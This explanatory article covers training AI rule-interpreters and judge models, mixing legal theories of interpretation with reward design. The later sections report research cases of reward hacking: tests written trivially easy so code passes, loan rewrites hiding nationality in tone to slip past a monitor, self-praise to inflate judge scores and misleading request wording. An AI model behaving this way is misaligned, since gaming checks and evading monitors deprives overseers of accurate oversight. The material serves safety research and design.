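# Training signals for fidelity in AI interpretation of rules

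## Rule-interpreting models and the rewards that train them

A rule-interpreting model, or interpreter, is a language model that decides what a written rule requires in a given case. It usually works beside a second model, the acting agent, which carries out a task subject to the rule. The acting agent might answer a customer's email or move records between two databases, and the interpreter decides whether doing so breaks the rule. The interpreter's output on one case is called a verdict. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, asked models whether a scenario violates a rule, allowed the answers yes, no and unsure, and coded them as 1, 0 and ½. Researchers call an interpreter a judge model when they use its verdicts to score or train another model.

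An interpreter has fidelity to the degree that its verdicts match what the rule requires, under a stated standard of correctness. Developers have to train for fidelity, and for that they need a fidelity signal, which is a measurable quantity that rises as interpretation improves. Candidates include experts' labels and agreement among several interpreters. Many rules have no agreed set of correct verdicts, so there is no simple way to check whether a candidate tracks fidelity or something else.

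### Why developers write rules for models

OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, in 2024. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons for putting so much in writing. A public text lets outsiders tell whether an odd behaviour is a bug or a choice, gives staff in different departments a shared vocabulary, and gives evaluators a list of what to test. It also makes up for limits in the models, which may fail to work out the right conduct from general goals and rarely know a user's full situation.

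OpenAI argues that even a highly capable model needs more guidance than an instruction such as "be helpful and safe". It accepts that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, where success has an objective test. But questions of value have no single answer that everyone accepts, so a model with only that instruction would have to draw the boundaries itself.

OpenAI's Model Spec ranks its rules and the instructions of developers and users by authority. Users cannot override the safety rule against helping with a bomb, but they can set aside the default against abuse by asking for a mocking "roast". In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the document around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* lists these as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty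 and transparency, human agency, and care, and reports that by OpenAI's own account current models do not yet fully reflect the new text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found a longer discussion of following both the letter and the spirit of an instruction. He also found that OpenAI's account of its highest-ranking rules now puts more emphasis on the exposure of private personal information.

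Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has moved further from itemised lists. Its earlier constitution was a list of standalone principles. *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) distinguishes two broad ways to guide a model: having it follow clear rules and decision procedures, or cultivating good judgment. Anthropic now prefers to explain its reasons because it wants models to apply broad principles in situations that specific rules don't cover, though it grants that such rules can make a model's actions more predictable. The new constitution keeps some fixed prohibitions, including a ban on helping with bioweapons, as Azar (2026) noted for Bloomberg in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*.

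Both changes add to the interpreter's work. An instruction to respect the spirit of a request, or to act on a principle in light of its reasons, requires a new judgment every time it comes up, whereas a filter that blocks a fixed list of words needs no interpreter.

### Where the interpreter sits

Interpreters do their work at two points: while a developer is training the acting agent, and later, when the agent is in use.

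Constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, is the standard example of using a model to interpret rules during training. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) describe its steps in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*. People first write a list of principles. A model that follows instructions, including harmful ones, then responds to risky requests. A copy of the model criticises each response against one randomly drawn principle, the original model revises the response, and the cycle repeats with new principles. The developers then train a new model on the revisions. In a second phase, the new model writes pairs of responses, a judge model picks the one in each pair that better fits a randomly drawn principle, and those preferences become the reward for further training. Azar reports that Anthropic also uses the 2026 constitution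 directly in training, both to produce synthetic data and to rank responses.

He and colleagues point out that a model interprets a principle both when it criticizes a response and when it chooses between two. Under a principle such as "minimize harm", the judge model may count only physical injury or also hurt feelings and damaged reputations, and it may switch between these readings unpredictably. Whichever reading it applies affects the acting agent's reward. According to Liao and colleagues, many pipelines of this kind draw individual rules from the constitution, collect a verdict on each and combine the verdicts into one score, so a misreading of a single rule affects the total without being flagged.

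At run time, the acting agent proposes an action, and the interpreter receives the proposal with the rule and returns a verdict. The surrounding software then allows the action, blocks it or refers it to a person. Some safety classifiers learn one fixed policy in training. Others read a policy that the operator supplies with the material to be judged, so a bank and a games company can use the same classifier under different rules, and either can change its rules without retraining it. DynaGuard, which Hoover and colleagues published in 2026, is a guardian model that works with user-defined policies. According to Liao and colleagues, its developers trained it on reference labels from a teacher model, so its accuracy on a new policy depends on how accurately the teacher interpreted other policies.

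A mistaken verdict at run time wrongly allows or blocks one action, and someone may notice, whereas a pattern of mistaken verdicts during training shapes how the acting agent behaves everywhere. In both cases, using an interpreter is worthwhile only if its own reward does not rise when the acting agent completes its task.

An agent without a separate model to interpret its rules still has to interpret them itself. He and colleagues gave GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, control of an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. After a passenger mentioned a lockdown over a deadly virus, a couple stepped in and insisted on going to the lobby. GPT-4 shut the doors to keep them inside for their safety. Told later that some time had passed, it let them out on the grounds that further confinement risked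 more harm than good. GPT-4 had interpreted the same law in two different ways, and no second model checked either interpretation.

### One rule and four cases

Suppose a company gives an AI agent access to its customer files, with the rule "do not share customer data with third parties without consent". The agent considers four actions, and in none of them has the company asked its customers for specific permission:

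- (A) selling the customer list to a data broker;
- (B) giving a customer's address to a parcel carrier;
- (C) uploading customer records to an analytics subcontractor;
- (D) publishing aggregate statistics about customers.

The sale to the broker (A) violates the rule on any ordinary reading, because the list is customer data, the broker is an outsider with its own purposes, and nobody agreed to the sale.

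In the parcel carrier case (B), the customer typed in an address so that somebody could deliver the order, and it is natural to find consent in the order itself. Read word by word, B looks much the same as A, since an address is customer data and a carrier is a separate company. But an interpreter that insisted on a signed form would halt the company's deliveries. To get B right, an interpreter needs some understanding of why people give out their addresses.

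How much the aggregate statistics (D) reveal about individual customers depends largely on facts that the description leaves out. An average over ten thousand customers reveals nothing about any one of them, but a table with a row for a village where the company has only one customer reveals a good deal about that person. An interpreter is therefore right to answer "unsure" and ask how small the groups are.

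The subcontractor case (C) is harder to settle with more facts. Someone could know everything about the upload and still not know whether a firm that works under contract, on the company's instructions and for the company's purposes, is a "third party" or an extension of the company. It is also unclear whether a customer who clicked through a privacy notice that mentions "service providers" has given "consent". Careful people could give reasons for either answer. Legal philosophers say that words have "open texture", meaning that some cases stay unsettled however carefully the drafter works. Theories of correct reading differ on what an interpreter should do in such cases.

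### Reinforcement learning and GRPO

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output and a scoring procedure assigns it a number, called the reward. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine what it produces, to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more probable. This requires no examples of good outputs, but it means the training can teach the model about a rule only through the reward.

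A single reward is hard to use, because a score of 0.6 might be excellent on a hard case and poor on an easy one. Some methods train a second network to predict what score to expect. Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO) instead compares several answers to the same prompt with one another. Liao and colleagues use GRPO and credit it to a 2024 paper by Shao and colleagues. One round for the broker sale (A) goes as follows.

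1. The software gives the interpreter a prompt with the rule and the facts of the sale.
2. The interpreter answers that prompt several times, say four. It picks its words with some randomness, so the answers differ. Suppose three end in "violation" and one in "no violation".
3. A reward function scores each answer. With "violation" as the key, the scores are 1, 1, 1 and 0.
4. The software subtracts the group's mean (0.75) from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation (0.43). The result is the answer's advantage: +0.58 for each of the three, −1.73 for the odd one out.
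5. The software changes the parameters so that the words of the three answers become more probable and the words of the fourth less so, in proportion to the advantages. A cap limits how far one step can go, and developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model.

The round then repeats with other prompts, many thousands of times.

The advantage applies to the whole answer, including any reasoning before the verdict. An interpreter that wrote "selling is always forbidden, so this is a violation" gets the same +0.58 as one that worked out who the broker was and whether the customers had agreed. The faulty reasoning leads to the right verdict in A, but it will lead to the wrong one the first time the company sells something harmless. OpenAI says its models fall short of the Model Spec partly because a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended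 reasons and then act differently in situations that training did not cover.

Because of the subtraction in step 4, every advantage is zero when all four answers earn the same score, and the round changes almost nothing. Once the interpreter reliably calls the broker sale a violation, that case stops contributing, and training depends on the cases where its verdicts still differ. Some of these cases are just difficult, but in others the verdicts differ because the rule's wording leaves the question open, and the answer key itself is in doubt.

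### Proxies, gaming and degenerate strategies

A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone optimises in place of the thing they want. For example, a telephone helpline manager who wants callers' problems solved might count calls closed per hour, because solved problems are hard to count. At first the count is informative, since skilled operators finish sooner. Once the manager ties bonuses to it, operators begin to pass difficult callers to another department and cut long conversations short. The count still accurately measures calls closed per hour, but it rises while fewer problems get solved.

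Every fidelity signal is a proxy in this sense. Gaming a signal means raising it without raising fidelity. A model can do this without intending to, because GRPO makes high-scoring answers more probable, including those that score well for bad reasons. If graders favour long, confident explanations, an interpreter may come to write longer and more confident ones while its verdicts stay the same.

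The crudest form of gaming is a degenerate strategy, a simple policy that earns high reward while ignoring the rule or the facts. A helpline worker, for example, could answer every call and hang up at once. An interpreter typically does this by giving the same verdict every time. If ninety of a hundred training cases are harmless, a model that always answers "no violation" earns 90 per cent of the available reward without reading the rule, and it lets the broker sale through. A reward for consistency alone is even easier to game, because a constant answer is perfectly consistent. To check for this, Liao and colleagues counted the verdicts of a judge model they had trained with GRPO and found that it still gave all three, which rules out collapse to a single answer, though such a count can miss subtler forms of gaming.

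### A reward for the subcontractor case

For the broker sale, almost any source of reward will work. A lawyer, a passer-by and an older language model would probably all give "violation" as the correct answer, so the interpreter would learn the same thing from each.

Now put the subcontractor case (C) through the same procedure. Suppose the four answers are one "violation", two "no violation" and one "unsure". The advantages depend on what the reward function takes as the key:

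| Interpreter's answer | Key: violation | Key: no violation | Key: unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | +1.73 | −1.00 | −0.58 |
| No violation | −0.58 | +1.00 | −0.58 |
| No violation | −0.58 | +1.00 | −0.58 |
| Unsure | −0.58 | −1.00 | +1.73 |

Every column has the same answers and arithmetic, but each trains a different interpreter. GRPO cannot determine which column is right. The key has to come from outside the algorithm, and for C the rule's text does not contain it.

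Worked examples attached to the rules could fill part of the gap. OpenAI says the examples in its Model Spec often use a hard prompt near a decision boundary, which is where C lies. Mowshowitz complains that many of the examples new in October 2026 have overdetermined answers and so don't show what the document requires in difficult cases. If he is right, they are answer keys for cases like A. No set of examples could be complete. OpenAI compares the Model Spec to a written constitution, which cannot cover every case and needs later rulings to resolve the messy ones.

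Liao and colleagues faced the same gap in their own training run, which used a simplified version of the Model Spec that they say has no "ground truth". They derived their answer key from a frozen copy of the model, saved before training. They collected the copy's verdicts on each rule separately, then rewarded the trained model based on the probability that its verdict on the whole set of rules matched what those separate verdicts implied. This reward can be computed for any case, including C. If the frozen copy tends to treat subcontractors as third parties, the trained model will learn to do the same when it judges the full set of rules, and the procedure doesn't test whether that reading of "third party" is correct.

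## What counts as a correct reading of a rule

A developer needs a standard of correctness to judge whether a frozen model reads "third party" correctly, and legal theorists have proposed several conflicting ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Interpretation* (2021), part of the problem is that most writers don't first ask what interpretation is supposed to find. A good method for finding a text's linguistic meaning may be a poor one for finding the best way to resolve a dispute. The entry favours a different aim, finding what a provision contributes to the content of the law. For the customer-data rule, that means finding what the rule requires of the company's agent.

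### Four standards for the subcontractor case

Intentionalists want interpreters to carry out what the lawmakers intended, even where that conflicts with the text. Suppose the company's privacy officer wrote the rule after a scandal about data brokers and never thought about subcontractors, so she had no actual intention about the upload in case C. Legal theorists have two substitutes for actual intention. One is a rationale, such as a committee report's, that courts treat as the intention whatever the lawmakers privately thought. The officer's covering memo could serve that purpose here. The other is the intention that a reasonable person would attribute to her. If the memo mentions only brokers, it suggests that C is no violation, but a reasonable person might suppose that an officer reacting to one leak wanted to prevent all leaks. Interpreters of AI rules may not have even a memo. He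 et al. point out that writing principles for Constitutional AI leaves no record like the legislative history that courts consult, though Anthropic's newer practice of explaining its reasons supplies some of what is missing.

Textualists reject the search for intentions and give priority to the words. Many American judges start from ordinary meaning, which *Speaking of Language* (2026) explains as the way members of the public might understand the text, today or when it was enacted. By that standard C is probably a violation, since the analytics firm is a separate company and most customers would call it a third party. But a developer shouldn't simply ask a language model for the ordinary meaning, because in the experiments of *Prompting from the bench* (2025), models' answers to such questions correlated at best moderately with people's. According to *Speaking of Language*, the strongest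 models are less sensitive than smaller ones to how a prompt frames the question, but they still sometimes give an implausible answer when they have to choose between yes and no.

Purposivists interpret the words in light of the purpose that reasonable lawmakers would have had. If the customer-data rule exists to stop outsiders from using the data for their own ends, C does not violate it, because the subcontractor works on the company's instructions. If the rule exists to limit how many places data can leak from, the upload defeats that purpose. The rule's wording is compatible with both purposes.

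The company could also give a privacy board the last word. If the board has ruled that firms under contract count as part of the company, C is not a violation, whatever the drafter meant. If it hasn't ruled, an interpreter can only predict what it would say. The American legal realist Karl Llewellyn once wrote that what officials do about disputes is the law itself. As the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart noted in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), Llewellyn later called those words unhappy, because law is also meant to control and guide officials. The board also cannot decide C by predicting its own decision. According to *Toward a Theory of Legal Interpretation*, a judge making an authoritative ruling ascertains what the law already is, and the judgment then helps to determine what the law is.

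So a faithful interpreter could call C a violation under one standard and permit it under another. *The Statutory Interpretation Muddle* (2019) concludes that lawyers have not agreed on a method, despite Justice Elena Kagan's remark that "we're all textualists now". Most practitioners probably mix methods, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and the theorists who defend mixing have mostly not worked out what to do when the methods conflict. A developer who collects labels has to choose a standard and should tell the annotators which one it is. If some annotators ask what customers would think and others ask what the rule is for, they can give C opposite labels without anyone making a mistake.

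### Core and penumbra

The standards disagree most in cases like C, and Hart's 1958 essay explains why such cases exist. His example is a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart argued that people could not communicate with a general word unless it had some undisputed standard instances. These form the word's core of settled meaning. Around it is a penumbra of debatable cases, which share some features with the standard instances and lack others, and new inventions keep adding to them. A judge cannot use logic to classify these cases, because she can deduce what follows from the rule only after deciding whether, for example, an aeroplane counts as a vehicle. "Fact situations do not await us neatly labeled", Hart wrote, and someone has to take responsibility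 for the decision.

Hart also described how a judge can get this wrong by picking out some features of the standard case (a car runs on land, carries a person and propels itself) and treating them as the definition of "vehicle" in every context. That judge would keep an electric toy car out of the park and let bicycles in, without asking what the rule was for. Similarly, an interpreter trained mostly on cases like the broker sale (A) might learn that any case involving customer data and a separate company is a violation, and it would then stop the parcels in B.

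Hart thought judges can still decide rationally in the penumbra by considering social aims, which need not be moral. But he refused to count those aims as part of the rule. He wrote that even if there are borderlines, "there must first be lines", and he thought that including the aims in the rule would obscure the fact that the settled core is law in a central sense and would suggest that every legal question is as open as the penumbral ones.

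Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, doubted that the core was so settled. As Schauer (2008) recounts, Fuller took Hart to mean that the ordinary meaning of individual words fixes the core. Fuller asked about patriots who want to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. A truck is a vehicle in ordinary language, yet few people would think the rule was meant to keep out monuments. The case of the parcel carrier (B) raises the same difficulty for the customer-data rule.

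Fuller's example affects which cases a developer can label with certainty. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on formally verified law as a reward signal, equates Hart's core with "bound determinations", where a conclusion follows from applying the rule directly, and the penumbra with "open-textured analysis". It lists war-memorial tanks among the uncertain cases, with toy cars and bicycles, although a tank is as much a vehicle as Fuller's truck. If that classification is right, dictionary definitions are not enough to identify the core cases, and someone has to judge which cases are clear before a program can verify the answers.

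### Whether hard cases have right answers

Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, held that nearly all hard cases have right answers. His main example in *No Right Answer?* (1978) is a statute that makes "sacrilegious contracts" invalid. Tom and Tim sign a contract on a Sunday, Tom sues to enforce it, and both the community and the legislators are divided over whether signing on a Sunday is sacrilegious. Hart would put the case in the penumbra. Dworkin replied that a vague word need not make the law vague, because lawyers have further tests for deciding what effect the word has. A legal system could hold that a vaguely worded statute changes the law only in cases its wording indisputably covers, which would make Tom's contract valid. Dworkin did not recommend this principle, but it shows that a rule can be determinate even when its wording is vague. A company could adopt a similar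 convention for its own rules, and C would then not be a violation.

Critics also objected that there can be no right answer where neither side can prove its case. Dworkin compared law to a game in which players argue about things that Dickens never states in *David Copperfield*, such as whether David had an affair with Steerforth. A player may assert the claim if it explains David's words and actions better than its denial would. Players can have good reasons and still disagree, and Dworkin saw no basis for calling those reasons illusory. In law, the corresponding test is whether an answer follows from the best justification of the settled law. Lawyers judge a justification by how much of the settled law it fits and by its merit as political morality.

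Even this game has questions without answers. Nothing in the novel bears on whether David had type-A blood, so players should neither assert it nor deny it. Dworkin accepted that a legal question could end in a similar tie, but he believed such ties must be extremely rare in the United States and Britain, where a theory must fit so much settled law. He allowed that two theories might well fit equally in an immature system with few settled rules. This concession weakens his argument when applied to AI rules, because a company with one short rule and no past decisions resembles an extremely immature legal system.

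The sceptics whom Dworkin was answering hold that some legal questions have no right answer. As he presents the view, some of them believe in a category between "valid" and "not valid", which he calls "inchoate", where the law leaves the judge free to decide either way. Others reject this category but say that neither description is true of the contract, just as it can be a mistake to say either that a man on the border of middle age is middle-aged or that he isn't. The first group would say that the judge is free in C because the rule grants that freedom, and the second would say it is because the rule doesn't address the question.

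Disagreement alone does not prove the sceptics right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against confusing uncertainty about the law with indeterminacy in the law. If annotators split evenly on C, the split alone does not show whether the question has no answer or has a difficult answer that half of them missed.

### One label, a distribution or none

If Dworkin is right, every case should have a single label, apart from the rare ties. At least one of the annotators who disagree about C would then be mistaken, and the developer should keep looking for the better-supported answer.

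Hart's view fits more naturally with a distribution over reasonable readings. If 60 of 100 careful readers call C a violation, the label is 0.6. Training would lose this split if it rewarded the interpreter for matching one reader picked at random. With a reward of 1 for each match, an interpreter that always answers "violation" averages 0.6, while one that answers "violation" 60 per cent of the time averages 0.52 (0.6² + 0.4²). Training would therefore favour the constant answer, and the minority reading would disappear. To preserve the split, the reward has to score a probability stated by the interpreter. Under a squared-error rule, the average penalty is 0.24 for reporting 0.6 and 0.4 for reporting 1, so the interpreter does best by reporting how readers divide.

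Hart's account also allows the developer to decide C outright, provided that everyone treats this as a new decision and not as something already in the text. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, argues that models are in the position of judges here. When several extrapolations from precedent are equally plausible, a judge turns to considerations such as justice or policy, and a model whose training data supports several answers also needs something beyond fit to select one. Caputo asks whose values should guide that choice. If the developer doesn't choose, the answer will depend on whatever the model absorbed in training.

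A sceptic would label only core cases and leave C out of the training set. This avoids pretending that the rule settles C, but the interpreter will still have to handle cases involving subcontractors at run time. It will then extrapolate from cases like A and B in a way that nobody chose.

### Consistent, predictable or acceptable, and still wrong

An interpreter's interpretations can be consistent, predictable or acceptable to readers and still be wrong. These qualities are usually easier to measure than correctness, so a developer may be tempted to use one of them in its place.

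An interpreter is consistent if it treats like cases alike, but it can be consistent and still misread the rule. For example, an interpreter that requires a signed form for every transfer to another company will wrongly block every transfer to a parcel carrier, however the agent words its request.

An interpreter is predictable if people can tell in advance what its verdict will be. For example, an interpreter might permit any transfer to a recipient described as a "partner". The sales staff discover this and sell the customer list to a "data partner", knowing the interpreter will permit it. That verdict is wrong, and the interpreter is also inconsistent, because it blocks the same sale when the request says "broker".

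A verdict is acceptable if its readers are satisfied with it. Suppose the table of statistics in D does include the village with one customer. An interpreter might explain fluently that aggregate figures identify nobody, and the privacy officer might agree and approve publication. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) observes that people often treat a model's polished, confident prose as the final answer, but are perhaps more likely to take another person's answer as a prompt for further thought. If so, readers' satisfaction is weaker evidence when a model wrote the explanation.

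Liao and colleagues measured consistency because they think OpenAI's Model Spec has no "ground truth", citing earlier findings that rules written in natural language are inherently ambiguous. They check whether a judge model's verdict on a whole ruleset matches its verdicts on the separate rules. A conflict doesn't show which verdict is mistaken. Liao and colleagues used the separate verdicts as their answer key, but say that training in the opposite direction would be equally valid.

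### Training without a complete answer key

Even without ground truth for every case, developers can train on more than consistency, because a rule can still have clear answers in many cases. The broker sale violates the rule under all four standards. The drafter had brokers in mind, ordinary readers would call the broker a third party, the sale defeats any plausible purpose of the rule, and no sensible board would allow it. Where the standards agree, a developer can label the case without choosing among them.

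The parcel carrier is also a clear case, and it is more useful for training because GRPO gains almost nothing from a case the interpreter already gets right. The most useful labels to collect are for cases that people find clear but the interpreter gets wrong, as an interpreter that reads rules literally does with B.

"This case is unsettled" can itself be a correct verdict. It means that reasonable readings of the rule lead to different verdicts and nothing authoritative settles which reading is correct. The verdict can be scored like any other, since an interpreter that calls the broker sale unsettled is wrong. For C, it is correct only until the privacy board rules. Dworkin's own game also allows this verdict, since a player who declines to say whether David had type-A blood responds correctly.

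A verdict is easier to check if the interpreter also lists the possible readings. Gur-Arieh and colleagues distinguish ambiguity, where a term has several discrete meanings, from vagueness, where one meaning has a blurred boundary. In C, "third party" is ambiguous because it could mean any separate company or any firm that acts for its own purposes, and "consent" is vague about how much a customer must have understood. They use the term "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a model selects one legitimate meaning and bypasses the people who would otherwise have argued about it. For example, after a new law prohibited books that depict "sex acts", an Iowa school district used ChatGPT in 2023 to screen its library catalogue because it did not want to review each book by hand.

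A plain "unsure", as in the scheme of Liao and colleagues, can mean that the rule is unsettled, that facts are missing, or that the model failed to find a clear answer. The remedies differ, since D needs more facts while C needs a decision from someone with authority. Labels for "unsettled" will also be controversial, because annotators will disagree about where the core ends, much as Dworkin predicted that scholars would dispute any example of a case without a right answer.

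The agent still has to know whether to upload the records. Gur-Arieh and colleagues grant that a model must often choose one interpretation to be useful. Courts also have to reach a decision, so they use closure rules, such as the burden of proof, which produce a result when the rest of the law does not. A company can write its own closure rule, for example that the software holds any transfer with an unsettled verdict until a person approves it. The interpreter can then accurately report that C is unsettled, and the records stay where they are until someone decides.

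## Keeping the acting agent's success out of the interpreter's reward

Rewarding the interpreter for tasks that the acting agent completes would teach it to prefer whichever reading of a rule lets the work go ahead. The company may still be drawn to this reward, because every transfer that its software holds leaves a task unfinished, and somebody will eventually ask why the interpreter stops so much work. Completed tasks are also easy to count, and the company bought the agent to complete them.

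Reward isolation means training the interpreter with a reward that does not depend on the agent's success. Let R(c, r, v, y) be the reward when the interpreter gives verdict v on case c under rule r and the agent's task ends with outcome y. The reward is isolated if R(c, r, v, y) = R(c, r, v, y′) for every case, rule and verdict and every pair of outcomes y and y′. Suppose the interpreter permits the upload to the analytics subcontractor (C) on two days, and the task fails on the second day because the subcontractor's server is down. If the reward is isolated, the interpreter gets the same reward on both days. Its verdicts can still affect the task, since a verdict of "violation" stops the upload.

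### What a completion reward teaches

The four sampled answers to C were one "violation", two "no violation" and one "unsure". Only the two "no violation" answers let the upload go ahead and the task finish. If a finished task earns 1, the rewards are 0, 1, 1 and 0, and GRPO turns them into advantages of −1, +1, +1 and −1. These numbers would be the same if a developer had labelled C "no violation". Training therefore treats the subcontractor as part of the company, although nobody has decided that it counts as such. The interpreter also learns to stop answering "unsure".

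Making the bonus small doesn't help. Suppose the reward is 1 for matching a label and only 0.01 for a finished task. In the broker sale (A), which has a label, the correct verdict gets 1 and the permissive one gets 0.01, so the bonus barely matters. C has no label, so its rewards are 0, 0.01, 0.01 and 0. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which is now 0.005, and the advantages are again −1, +1, +1 and −1. A bonus too small to affect the labelled cases can therefore determine the interpreter's reading of every unlabelled one, and a developer who checks only the labelled cases would see nothing wrong.

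### Tracing the reward through a diagram

Developers can look for this problem before training by drawing a causal influence diagram, a graph with nodes for an agent's decision, its utility (here, the reward) and other variables, and arrows that show what causes what. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) define an "instrumental control incentive" on a variable X. Roughly, this incentive exists if the decision's effect on X, considered separately from its other effects, changes the utility an optimal agent can expect. They prove that a diagram with one decision allows such an incentive exactly when it contains a directed path from the decision through X to the utility.

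When an interpreter receives a completion bonus, its verdict affects whether the agent finishes the task, which in turn affects the interpreter's reward. The developer cannot remove the first link, because an interpreter whose verdicts never affected the agent would be useless. Removing the second link leaves the interpreter with no reason to control the outcome, under any choice of numbers. Everitt and colleagues apply the same fix to a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks, which it can increase by changing users' opinions. They propose rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences.

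The diagram shows whether an incentive is possible but not how strong it is, and its accuracy is limited by the developer's knowledge of the causes. Most problems come from causal links missing from the diagram.

### One reward or one network for both jobs

The agent's success enters the interpreter's reward most directly when a developer trains the two as a team, with one score for the whole run. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a close analogue in which one language model did both jobs. It first wrote test cases for a programming problem, which amounts to interpreting what the problem requires, and earned reward if the tests were valid and correct. It then wrote code and earned reward for passing its own tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning credited the test-writing step with the reward from both steps. The model learned to write tests that were correct but so simple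 that almost any code would pass, and its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back.

MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose actions that maximise the immediate reward plus all the reward expected later. MONA maximises only the immediate reward plus an approval score, an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to act with the future in mind, but only in ways the overseer can recognise as useful. In the programming experiment, both methods received the same scores for each step. The MONA model earned less measured reward but did better on the held-back tests.

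The equivalent remedy for an interpreter is a reward that nothing after the verdict can affect. *CompassJudger-2* (2025) describes a judge model whose reward depends only on the prediction it writes in the position reserved for its verdict.

Separate rewards are not enough if one network both acts and interprets the rules. Each update that makes the agent better at finishing tasks also changes the parameters that produce verdicts, so task success affects the interpreter even though the interpreter's own reward excludes it. In most settings in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025), models followed a written constitution less as reinforcement learning went on, even when their prompts told them to follow it rigorously.

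In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a model answer school mathematics problems, judge its answers without an answer key, and train on the ones it accepted. A hidden check against the true answers measured its accuracy. The judge's acceptance rate rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while accuracy stayed at about 20 per cent. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, with the same algorithm and data, the inflation in acceptance disappeared. The gap between acceptance and accuracy was this wide because the answer format suppressed the model's reasoning. It fell to about 0.1 with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, where the model was usually right.

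Developers can keep the interpreter as a separate, frozen model. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) uses this arrangement. Two debaters share one model and train together, the judge receives no updates, and the researchers treat a fall in the judge's accuracy as the sign of gaming. That measurement is needed because freezing the judge doesn't stop the agent from learning to fool it. When Zhou froze the original judge, its acceptance of wrong answers still rose from 65 to 89 per cent after training, and judges from other model families also accepted more of them. Making the judge commit to its own answer before using the one under review cut its acceptance of wrong answers from 71.9 to 1.2 per cent, because it then accepts a wrong answer only if it has independently made the same mistake.

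An interpreter could likewise give a verdict on the bare facts before it reads the agent's argument for going ahead. This should work best for cases like the broker sale. In C, there is no true answer for the first verdict to approximate, but it is at least free of the agent's influence.

### Choosing among finished interpreters

The agent's success can also shape the interpreter after training, if the developer uses it to choose between versions. Suppose a developer saves ten versions of an interpreter trained with isolated rewards, all equally accurate on the broker sale (A) and the parcel carrier (B), but some more willing than others to permit uploads to subcontractors. If the developer connects each version to the agent and keeps the one with which the agent finishes the most work, that will tend to be the most permissive version, even though the agent's success never entered any reward.

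The alternative is to choose a version before the agent runs, by testing each one on a fixed set of cases with settled verdicts. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends such a test whenever a new judge model replaces an old one. If the new judge can no longer tell the test cases apart, the developer should withhold it. If it ranks them in a different order, the developer has to rescore the old material. Recalibrating is enough only if all its scores have moved together. The test also needs some unsettled cases, where the right verdict is "unsure", because the ten versions in the example differ only on those cases.

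### What the agent tells the interpreter

An interpreter usually learns about a case from the agent's own request, and the agent earns reward when the request succeeds. Training can therefore teach the agent to use wording that gets permission, as the sales staff did when they called a broker a "data partner".

Farquhar and colleagues showed that a model can convey prohibited information through subtle wording. In their second experiment, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application after seeing only the rewrite. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite. In the constructed data, the sign of the applicant's cash flow gave the correct decision 70 per cent of the time, and nationality gave it every time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality,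 but the monitor found almost nothing to penalise because the rewrites conveyed nationality through tone. For a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, the rewrite described a very low ratio of debt to income. For an English teacher with the same figures, it included a warning that she had very little disposable income. The model trained with MONA reached roughly the best score possible without nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

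In the same paper, the researchers tried computing the approval score by passing the rewritten application to a frozen copy of the decision-maker and checking its decision. The model quickly learned to encode nationality in a way the frozen copy could detect. By analogy, a developer who scores an agent's description of an upload by whether a frozen interpreter then permits the upload will train the agent to write persuasive descriptions. The score should instead depend on whether the description is accurate and complete.

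Interpreters also tend to rely on the record they receive. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested judges that used an incomplete record to check whether documents were current. The judges missed faults that the record left out, and rewording the record did not help. Warning them that the record was incomplete restored most or all of the lost catches for two of the four judges, but false alarms rose to about the level of judges with no record, so the judges seem to have started ignoring it.

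Letting the interpreter read the sources directly is safer. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), the judge sees the source passage and the scoring criteria, while the model under training sees only the question. For C, the interpreter would read the subcontractor's contract and the privacy notice, and the agent would supply only the proposed action. A program should check any part of the agent's text that it can. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains models to predict how software environments respond to agents, reports that models can learn to insert praise of their own output to raise a judge's score. Part of the reward therefore comes from a rule-based check that gives such praise no credit.

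### Labels from people with a stake

If the sales department labels the training cases, the labels will favour finished sales even if the reward formula is perfectly isolated. Regulators have had this problem with human auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors reported 7 per cent of plants as exceeding the limit for particulate matter, when 59 per cent did. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit.

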